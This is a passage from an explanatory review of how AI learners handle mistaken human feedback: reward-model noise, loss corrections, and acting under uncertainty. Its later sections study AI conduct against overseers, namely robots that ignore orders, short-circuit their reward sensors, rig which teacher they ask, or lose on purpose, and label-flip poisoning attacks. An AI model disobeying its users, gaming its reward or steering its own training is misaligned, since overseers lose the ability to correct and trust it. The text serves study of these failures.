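P₁(X | M) ∝ P(M maximizes P₀(X | M) | X) × P₀(X | M)

where P₀ is the literal reading and P₁ is the reading that takes the user's choice of message into account. The assistant can repeat the step to allow for users who anticipate P₁, although in this example a second round changes nothing.

People don't always think this carefully about their words, so Wentworth would replace the ideal communicator with a rough model of a person. Suppose that 30% of users press a random button that truthfully describes the draft they want. Someone who wants the short, plain draft then presses "short" 15% of the time, while someone who wants the short, technical one always does. When a user presses "short", the assistant should now be 87% sure that they want the technical draft.

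Wentworth would even have the system treat its own source code as a message from its programmers. Programmers write code because they expect it to do what they want, so the system might recognize a bug as a mistake and do what they intended. If the original code and model of people were accurate enough, the system could correct the remaining errors. But Wentworth acknowledges that this solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, because developers would still need to start with a good enough model of people. And if the system starts too far from the truth, it has no fixed assumptions to rely on, because it can override all of them.

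Demski objected that the proposal builds in one particular model of communication, which the system might never be able to revise. If the system is built to assume that people always choose their words to inform, for example, it will misread someone who is being polite. Demski preferred to work out how a system can learn at every level, and then teach it about communication. Treating the source code as a message might let the system revise its model of communication, but Demski thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that a system could do it.

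### Would a good-enough interpretation do?

Rohin Shah doubts that learners need to meet such demanding criteria. When people reason in the abstract, they often overlook considerations that would be obvious to them in a concrete case, so their feedback about how to learn may be poor. Shah suggests that a learner could interpret feedback imperfectly and still produce good outcomes, especially if it has a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful. He is more sympathetic to another of Demski's aims, that the system should do as well as the limits of human reasoning allow.

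Shah also suspects that the Boltzmann model has succeeded simply because it makes feedback uncertain, and thinks most models that favor better options without ruling any out would look much the same.

Treating labels as uncertain may be enough when mistakes are random, but the assistant in the tax-law example did this for every label and still went wrong. Chan and colleagues' simulations better support Shah's broader point, because knowing only the type of a teacher's bias often helped the learner a lot. A good-enough interpretation may therefore need to identify the kind of mistake people are making, even if it gets the details wrong.

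## Do reward models trained on human preferences tolerate mistaken labels?

Most reward models account for human error only through the Boltzmann formula, which makes mistakes more likely when two responses are close in quality. Developers fit the models to thousands of comparisons and rely on the correct labels to outweigh the mistaken ones. This often works when the mistakes are random and the better response is easy to tell from the worse one, but it works much less well when the mistakes follow a pattern.

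### One best fit instead of a posterior

A reward model is a single set of scores, chosen to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, treats the change in how readily the model produces a response as that response's score:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before this training. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point and does not measure the teacher's consistency. DPO minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss on these scores.

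Suppose four raters compare two responses and three of them pick A. If nothing else affects the scores, a reward model trained on all four labels scores A higher by ln 3, or about 1.10, which predicts that raters pick A 75% of the time. A Bayesian learner that assumes one response is better and that each label has a 20% chance of being wrong predicts almost the same rate, 76%, but it also assigns a 94% probability to A being better. If 400 raters had split 300 to 100, that probability would be almost 100%. The reward model's gap would still be 1.10, because it depends on the proportion of raters who pick A and not on how many raters there are.

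Using Bayes' rule in training doesn't necessarily change this. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prior guess at a robot's reward, such as an engineer's formula, and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. The method looks for the most probable correction given the prior and the labels, called a maximum a posteriori estimate. The result is still one reward function, with no record of how probable the alternatives were.

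Random flips distort an ordinary reward model even with unlimited labels, though they don't reverse its preferences. If raters would pick the better response 99% of the time in one comparison and 73% in another, a flip rate of 20% lowers these shares to 79% and 64%. Both responses still win, but their leads in reward shrink from 4.6 and 1.0 to 1.35 and 0.57. The first lead falls from 4.6 times the second to 2.4 times, which matters if a system has to trade one against the other. Limited data causes a worse problem, because most pairs have only one label and a large network can memorize it whether or not it is correct.

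### How many labels are wrong?

Disagreement between annotators is easier to measure than labeling error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

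The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual errors and other defects in the responses, which some annotators miss or mind less than others, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure annotation error, such as carelessness or misread instructions, accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. That would be under 10% of all MultiPref pairs and under 6% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude mistakes shared by all the annotators, since those produce no disagreement.

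Most public datasets don't allow this analysis because they contain only one annotator's label or a single consensus label per pair. One of the best known is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are noise. The published labels alone can't show how much of that noise is error and how much is sincere disagreement.

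AI raters disagree too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of language models tested gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples from the BeaverTails dataset. According to the paper, human annotators are likely to differ more.

People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% in the PluriHarms dataset. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words.

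These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model, and the more lenient raters may simply have held different views. Still, a single flip rate, equal in both directions, would describe this data badly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels also shift systematically as a rater's own state changes during the work.

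### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known and the flips are random, a developer can change the loss so that the mistakes cancel on average. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary loss when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser, and let L(l, w) be the loss if the label said the opposite. The corrected loss is

L_c(w, l) = ((1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε)

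In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the name rDPO for DPO with this correction and credit the method to a 2024 paper by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan.

To see why it works, suppose the correct label is A over B. The recorded label says so with probability 1 − ε and says the reverse with probability ε, so the expected corrected loss is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε) + ε × [(1 − ε)L(B, A) − εL(A, B)] / (1 − 2ε)

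The two L(B, A) terms cancel. The L(A, B) terms add up to L(A, B) × ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals L(A, B) because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The average loss is therefore the same as it would have been with clean labels.

At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 × L(w, l) − 0.33 × L(l, w). Suppose A is truly preferred to B and the current scores put A ahead by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one, which averages 0.51 over noisy labels. The corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

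The price is greater variance. The correction divides by 1 − 2ε, so it stretches the difference between a correct and a flipped label by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). With a score gap of 1, the standard deviation of one label's loss is

√(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

which is 0.67 at a flip rate of 20%, 2.4 at 40% and 5.0 at 45%. To estimate the average loss equally precisely, the learner needs about 14 times as many labels at 40% as at 20%, and 56 times as many at 45%. At 50% the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

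A second weakness comes from memorization. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, L(l, w) exceeds L(w, l) by the score gap m between the recorded winner and loser, so the corrected loss is L(w, l) − εm/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 20%, the second term lowers the loss by a third of a point for every point added to the gap, without limit. A network that can fit each pair separately will therefore keep widening the gap, even on mislabeled pairs. The effects of mistaken labels cancel only across many labels that the network has to treat alike.

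### Putting the flip rate inside the likelihood

A Bayesian learner would handle flips differently, by including them in the probability of each label. If the scores give the recorded label a probability p, the loss becomes

−ln( (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) )

This is the lapse formula from earlier with α = 2ε. The loss on any one label is at most −ln ε, which is 1.61 at a flip rate of 20%, so a label the model doesn't fit adds only a limited amount to the total loss.

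Another common method, label smoothing, gives each label's reverse some weight by minimizing (1 − ε) × L(w, l) + ε × L(l, w), where ε is the assumed flip rate. Xu and colleagues call the DPO version cDPO. Smoothing discourages the model from widening the gap between two responses' rewards beyond ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%.

The table shows how strongly one label affects the scores under each method, with ε set to 0.2. A negative number means the label narrows the score gap it would normally widen.

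| Recorded winner's lead in the current scores | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss (rDPO) | Label smoothing (cDPO) | Flip rate in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the label strongly contradicts the scores. The corrected loss responds most to this label, while the likelihood version barely responds. As with the lapse term, a weak response helps only if the scores are mostly right.

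With a correct flip rate and unlimited data, the corrected loss and the likelihood version both lead to the same scores as clean labels. The corrected loss works with any loss function, while the likelihood version needs a formula for the probability of each label. But the corrected loss can't serve as a likelihood in Bayes' rule. In the example above, it would imply probabilities of 1.02 and 0.19 for the two possible labels.

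Both methods are designed for labels flipped at random at a known rate. Neither would have helped the assistant in the tax-law example, because there were no correct labels on wrong tax answers to offset the mistaken ones.

### How much random noise can standard training take?

Im and Li studied training without any correction for mistaken labels. Their theory covers DPO, which uses a logarithmic loss, and two related methods, IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss. They treat each example as a point in the network's internal representation. Examples with opposite correct answers form two clusters, and training must find a boundary between them.

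If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate ε is nearly 50%, given enough data. If the clusters overlap more, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 10% flips to 40% multiplies that number by at least 16. The same 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor appears in the variance of the corrected loss, because random flips weaken the signal in the labels by a factor of 1 − 2ε whichever loss the developer uses.

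Researchers tested tolerance of mistaken labels by training Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on statements that do or don't express a particular attitude. They raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50% in steps of five points and averaged ten runs at each step. The model's average representations of the two classes were 5.1 units apart for "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.3 apart for an attitude to a topic in decision theory. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger share of flipped labels for the second attitude. A version of the model trained to follow instructions separated the classes more widely and was more accurate under noise, while a smaller model did worst.

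The same flip rate can therefore be harmless for one model and dataset and damaging for another. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and, if it is small, using a noise-tolerant method. However, their examples had only two possible answers, which is much simpler than judging open-ended responses. They also remark that the theorem should still apply, using the average flip rate, when some examples are more likely to be flipped than others, but that can be true only if the flips depend little on the examples' content.

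### Flips that depend on the example

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, replaces the constant flip rate in the likelihood with a separate flip probability for each pair. It estimates this probability from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the language model, and the gap between their scores. Training alternates between updating the flip estimates and updating the language model. If the estimate for a pair rises above 50%, the method treats the label as evidence for the other response.

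The researchers flipped labels in two datasets using a formula based on the same kinds of features. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the altered data and measured how often its scores ranked clean test pairs correctly. These are the results for UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | cDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 67.2% | 73.1% |
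| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 59.0% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss did worse than guessing. Its guarantee doesn't cover flips concentrated in one kind of pair, and its effect on every recorded label is strongest at high flip rates. With larger models and the same flip rate, FA-DPO scored about 79%, while ordinary DPO scored 65% on Llama-3.1-8B and 62% on Mistral-7B.

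Response quality didn't always follow these figures. On UltraFeedback, an AI judge preferred the DPO-trained model's responses to the starting model's 67% of the time with no added flips and 64% of the time with 40% of the labels flipped. On the second dataset, HH_Golden, where chosen and rejected responses differ much more, flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, while FA-DPO kept a win rate of 89%.

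The test favored FA-DPO because the flips followed a formula of the type it is designed to fit. The researchers made the task harder by letting it use only the length features, but length was still one of the real causes of the flips. The method also needs a reasonable language model to start with. In one comparison with 20% of labels flipped, skipping an initial phase for estimating the flips cut accuracy from 99% to 85%.

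FA-DPO can handle mistakes that its features predict. But if raters really want different things from long and short answers, the same features would predict that too, and the method could wrongly treat a real preference as a mistake.

### Noise tied to features of behavior

Researchers who train simulated robots on comparisons between clips of behavior usually replace human raters with scripted ones, so that they know the right answers. B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, introduced several scripted raters with human-like failings. One makes random mistakes, one is short-sighted, and one has no preference when two clips are about equally good. Even a 10% error rate led to poor performance.

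Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, went further by testing teachers whose mistakes depend on what they see. For example, some err on clips that look alike, and others on clips in which the robot's movements differ a lot in force. They flipped between 10% and 40% of labels and trained three simulated robots with RIME, which filters out suspicious labels. RIME keeps labels that are likely under its current reward model and reverses those that appear badly wrong.

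RIME sometimes failed completely when the mistakes followed a pattern. With 40% of the labels flipped, a running robot called HalfCheetah scored 309 on average when the flips were random, 2 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model could least distinguish, and almost exactly 0 when they fell on pairs that were both hard to distinguish and similar in behavior. RIME detects mistakes by checking whether labels conflict with the reward model's predictions, and a wrong label conflicts little with an uncertain prediction.

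Other patterns of mistaken labels did less harm than random ones. With 40% of labels flipped, a walking robot scored 360 when the flips were on pairs of similar clips and 120 when they were random, probably because mislabeling two similar clips misleads the reward model only slightly. These scores are averages of five runs that varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Filtering didn't reliably beat doing nothing about noise. The researchers compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME failed to be consistently the best in 94% of the HalfCheetah conditions, 63% of the conditions for a walking robot and 56% for a four-legged one. SURF, one of the three methods without a filter, often did worst. It uses its own reward model to label extra clips, which may multiply the teacher's mistakes.

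In an experiment with AI teachers, the flip rate alone was a poor guide to how well the learner did. In CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, a small vision-language model mislabeled 46% of pairs. The learner still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the AI teacher's mistakes involved nearly identical images. In a harder soccer task, its labels were again about as accurate as random guesses, and the learner failed.

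### Deliberate flips

An attacker who can change labels will choose the ones that do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defense that doesn't need to find the altered labels. It applies to simple models whose scores are weighted sums of features. If the scores give a label probability p, the label pushes the model's weights in one direction with strength 1 − p, and the reversed label would push them in the opposite direction with strength p. These strengths add up to 1, so the effect of a flip depends only on how much the two responses' features differ, which the defender can calculate before training.

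If the attacker can flip at most K labels, the defender discards the K pairs whose flips would matter most, whether or not their labels were actually flipped. A milder version only gives these pairs less weight. The researchers prove a limit on how far any attack of up to K flips can move the trained model from one trained on clean data.

They tested both versions on 160,000 comparisons, with the labels flipped on 48,000 (30%). They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. When they flipped the most influential pairs, the divergence from a model trained on clean labels was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.018 with discarding and 0.064 with reduced weights. The defense is well suited to this attack because it targets the same pairs.

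Another attack was designed to steer the model toward a chosen behavior. Discarding pairs helped against this attack only when combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. The combination gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

The defender has to discard good data along with bad, and for smaller attacks this can do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also fails if the defender underestimates K, and it covers only the simple models, although the researchers ran preliminary tests on small neural networks. The method could limit the harm from influential mistakes of any origin, but it doesn't protect against many small mistakes that all push the model in the same direction.

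### Labels that a reward model never fits

A reward model that disagrees with its training labels may have failed to learn them, or it may have resisted mistakes in them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined such cases in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 pairs, using two versions of an open reward model. One was trained only on other datasets, and the other was trained on HH-RLHF as well.

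Training on HH-RLHF raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. On 18% of pairs, it disagreed with the label both before and after training. On another 8%, it agreed before training but disagreed afterwards.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, judge whether each response was helpful and harmless. It rated the two responses equally in 73% of pairs. When it preferred one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had always ranked in line with that label, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had always ranked against it.

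Some of those labels are probably mistakes that the reward model was right not to learn. But the two models may have the same bias because they were trained on similar text. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models may share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. Without fresh human judgments of the disputed pairs, we can't tell from the models' agreement whether they or the annotators were right.

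SEAL also estimates how much each of a list of features adds to the score a reward model gives a response. Being harmless lowered the score by 0.85 points before training on HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards. Eloquence, which nobody had intended to reward, still raised the score by 0.81 points after training, down from 1.40.

In a final test, another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive in tone, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. Both effects are small, but they show that the reward model relied partly on tone to fit the labels.

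### When raters contradict each other

Contradictory labels can lead a reward model to rely on superficial features such as text format. This happened in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from carefully checked data, when the data included pairs that expressed opposite preferences. Recording beforehand what each preference was about helped to avoid the problem.

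Reward models also tend to obscure disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that the models favored one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Developers usually train on the majority label, which removes the evidence of disagreement, but training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem. Even on MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of being preferred.

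Their alternative gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, with a wide spread if people are likely to disagree about the response. Given one pair that divided annotators and one on which they agreed, the best model of this kind had a success rate 16 percentage points higher than a standard reward model's at telling which was which. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also studies models that predict an average and a spread, using four datasets with several annotations per pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents a model that learns a full distribution over possible rewards.

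The votes on a pair alone don't determine the spread. If rewards are normally distributed, a 75% to 25% split fits a difference in reward with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits one with a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 2. The same ambiguity of scale prevents a learner from separating β from the size of the rewards.

A wide spread learned from raters' disagreement also differs from a Bayesian learner's doubt about which reward function is correct. That doubt should shrink as labels accumulate, while more labels only make the estimate of disagreement more precise. A model that has seen few examples of legal advice should be uncertain about it even if all its raters agreed, and the learned spread needn't reflect that uncertainty.

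In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate a posterior over groups of users rather than over reward functions. Their method, PREC, learns one reward model per group from clips that users have marked good or bad, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which group each user belongs to.

Pooling the labels of similar users helps average out their mistakes, and it keeps a minority's sincere preferences from being treated as noise. But PREC assigns each user to their most probable group and gives their labels only a small fixed weight in training the other groups' reward models. If there are two groups, a user with a 90% chance of belonging to one counts as much toward its reward model as a user with a 51% chance.

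## How should a learner act while the feedback may be wrong?

A learner can reason correctly from its feedback and still be 80% sure of something false. How it should act then depends on the stakes and on how much time and effort another question would take, and its posterior doesn't measure either.

Suppose a user wants short answers but picked the longer draft by mistake the first time. With a known flip rate of 20%, the assistant is 80% sure after that choice that the user wants thorough answers. It now has to reply to an important client on the user's behalf. A reply of the length the user wants scores 10 points, one of the wrong length loses 30, and sending nothing scores 0.

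### Act, ask or wait

Under the assistant's own probabilities, a long reply has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points, and a short one has an expected value of −22. If the assistant can't ask, it should send the long reply. With these stakes, sending a reply is better than waiting whenever the assistant is more than 75% sure that the reply is the right one.

Now let it ask again for 1 point of the user's time. There is a 68% chance that the user says "thorough", which raises the assistant's belief to 94% and makes the long reply worth 7.65. Otherwise the belief falls to 50%, either reply is worth −10, and the assistant waits. Before the cost, asking is worth 0.68 × 7.65 = 5.2 points, which is 3.2 more than sending the long reply at once. The question is therefore worth asking at any price below 3.2. In general,

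value of a question = Σ P(y) × max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)]

where y runs over the possible answers, U(a) is the value of action a, and each maximum is over the available actions.

A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the learner does. If a reply of the wrong length lost only 2 points, the long reply would be worth 7.6, and it would still be as good as any other option after the answer "short". The assistant should then send the long reply without asking, even though its posterior is the same as before.

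If the assistant can keep asking questions for 1 point each, its best plan is to ask until one answer leads by two and then send that kind of reply. At that point it is 94% sure of the answer. It expects this plan to earn 5.7 points. An observer who knows that the user wants short answers can calculate that the assistant will send the wrong reply about one time in four and lose 3.2 points on average, including the points spent on questions. Sending the long reply immediately would have lost 30 points.

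These figures assume independent mistakes, so they don't hold for a user who would misunderstand every question in the same way.

### Asking about what the teacher neglected

A person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop while paying little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The robot will still use those movements to form a belief about how close is acceptable.

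In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot sorts the features of a task into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes that the rest have almost no weight. It then asks the person to compare the two movements it expects to learn the most from. Because most of its remaining doubt is about the neglected features, it tends to choose movements that differ in those.

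In simulations, a robot arm first received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. After five questions, the new method achieved 13% more reward on average than a standard one, which kept the flawed beliefs and had to use its early questions to correct them. After ten questions, the advantage was 11%. The largest advantage in any one setting was 31%, after four questions.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and these explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked especially well together. Participants also found the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study didn't test what happens when it sorts them wrongly. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped the robot learn at first but later hurt its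 learning. Answers about one feature alone don't show how to weigh it against the others.

### Obeying an order or inferring what it was for

A user may also give an order that conflicts with what the assistant has inferred. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that its user wants short replies, and the user orders a long one. At a flip rate of 20%, the assistant is still 96% sure after the order that the user wants a short reply. If its model is right, disobeying will please the user far more often than obeying.

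Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and can ignore it. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, acting on its posterior works at least as well on average as always obeying, and works better unless the person always gives the best order. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more from acting on its posterior, but the gain comes more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

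In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features that people cared about sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm: the robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually reached the full gain over simple obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a more complex model.

They also found a use for a cruder learner, which keeps only the values that make the orders most probable. A wrong β only rescales those values, so it doesn't affect the learner's actions. The learner also obeys a person's first order if some set of values would make that order best.

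The robot can use this property to check its model. It obeys its first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order so far. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were. But the simulated people made only random errors, and the user who can't check answers about tax law could mislead a robot even if its model had every relevant feature.

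### Handing over when the leading hypotheses disagree

A more cautious learner could try to do only what the person would have done, and hand over the decision when it can't tell what that is. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that works as follows:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about how the person acts and keeps the leading ones. A hypothesis stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything above it.
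2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives to the person taking that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the person to decide.

Suppose one leading hypothesis gives the user a 90% chance of sending a long reply and a 10% chance of sending a short one, while another puts those chances at 20% and 80%. The learner sends a long reply 20% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and the other 70% of the time it asks the user. It does this even if it considers the first hypothesis four times as probable as the second.

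The chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out of the leading group is at most α divided by its prior probability. With a prior of 1% and an α of 0.01%, the limit is 1%. A smaller α is safer but keeps more hypotheses in the group, so the learner asks more often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks less often over time, and that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the learner in charge. But the guarantees are very loose. With two actions and the numbers above, their upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

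The learner did far better than that in a small simulation. It took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who each leave once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. It started with about 530,000 hypotheses. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked the agent for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

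The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses describes the person correctly, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic. A good imitator also copies the person's mistakes, so if it took over from the tax-law user, it would approve the same convincing but wrong answers.

### When the feedback is wrong in one place

Sometimes the situation a learner is in corrupts the feedback it gets about that situation. A cleaning robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that a learner can do little about this without further assumptions.

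Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If a situation's true value is r in one world, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is 1 − r in the other. The sensor in the mirror world is faulty in a way that makes the readings in both worlds identical. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. So if every kind of sensor fault is possible, every strategy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum, the same limit as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

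The next result is more surprising, because the robot can do badly even when only a few situations have faulty readings, many situations are good, and it can go wherever it likes and stay there. Suppose a Bayesian robot visits ten situations and then settles in the one with the highest expected value. In one possible world with the same readings, that situation is really worth 0.1, and the one that looked worst is worth 1. Only two readings need to be wrong. The robot then loses 0.9 points at every step, forever, even though it treats the readings as evidence about value and doesn't want high readings for their own sake.

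This is a worst case, and a robot with a sound prior will rarely end up in such a world. If it does, it will never find out, because it can get evidence about a situation only by being in it.

Feedback about other situations can solve this problem. A person in the kitchen can tell the robot what standing in the shower is worth, and the short circuit can't affect that answer. Suppose there are two places, and at most one distorts the feedback the robot gets there. If the robot learns about each place only while in it, and gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If it instead gets feedback about both places while in each one, and the answer is "0 and 1" both times, that answer must be right, because it could only be wrong if both places distorted feedback.

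Everitt and colleagues show that a Bayesian robot's average regret shrinks to zero if it can learn about every situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number that could be faulty. In the second case, the majority is always right. This works for faults that depend on where the robot is, but not for a user who can't judge answers about tax law, because moving the robot doesn't improve the user's judgment.

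### When the learner can influence what it is taught

An assistant that can write short replies more easily than long ones might ask its user about length when the user is running for a train and will probably prefer short ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners like this, which pursue a reward while their actions affect which reward they learn.

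In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 points and succeeding as a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. The child will ask the mother even if asking her lowers the score by a point for either career, because 9 is still more than 1.

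Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the learner can't change the average of the rewards it might end up with, so that

Σ P(h | π) × E[R | h]

is the same for every way of acting π. Here h is a complete history of what the learner did and saw, and R is the reward function it learned. Conservation of expected evidence guarantees this for a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are about fixed facts.

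An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black and rewards it for winning with that color. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

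Ruling this out requires a stronger property, uninfluenceability, which means that the reward depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't change. The child's question has this property if the parents are sure to agree, because asking either one then reveals what both think.

The researchers tested these ideas in a small grid, where the learner had to walk to a parent to ask and lost 0.1 points for every move. They compared a standard learner with one that pursued whatever reward the mother would have named if the learner had gone straight to her. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

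| What the parents would say | What the standard learner did | Its true reward | Reward of the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the learner knows this | Walked to the mother to hear an answer it already knew | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the learner knows this | Avoided both parents and took the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

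A similar fix would tell a system to pursue the goal that people would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The system could still write its own note, but that note would not be evidence of what people would have written. However, someone has to define that hypothetical goal precisely in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. An uninfluenceable learner can also have a bad goal, such as finding out what the mother wants and then doing the opposite.

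### Does Bayesian reasoning prevent over-optimization?

A learner that doesn't interfere with its teacher can still go wrong by searching too hard for the option with the highest estimated value. If a reward model scores 100 equally good drafts, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring draft will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a more reliable one.

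Bayes' rule seems to offer a remedy by discounting high scores. If the real quality of drafts and the error in their scores both have a standard deviation of 1, a draft that scores 3 points above average should be expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. The 2023 *AISC team report* shows that this correction is exactly right when the learner's probabilities are ideal. The option with the highest expected value then turns out, on average, as good as the learner expected.

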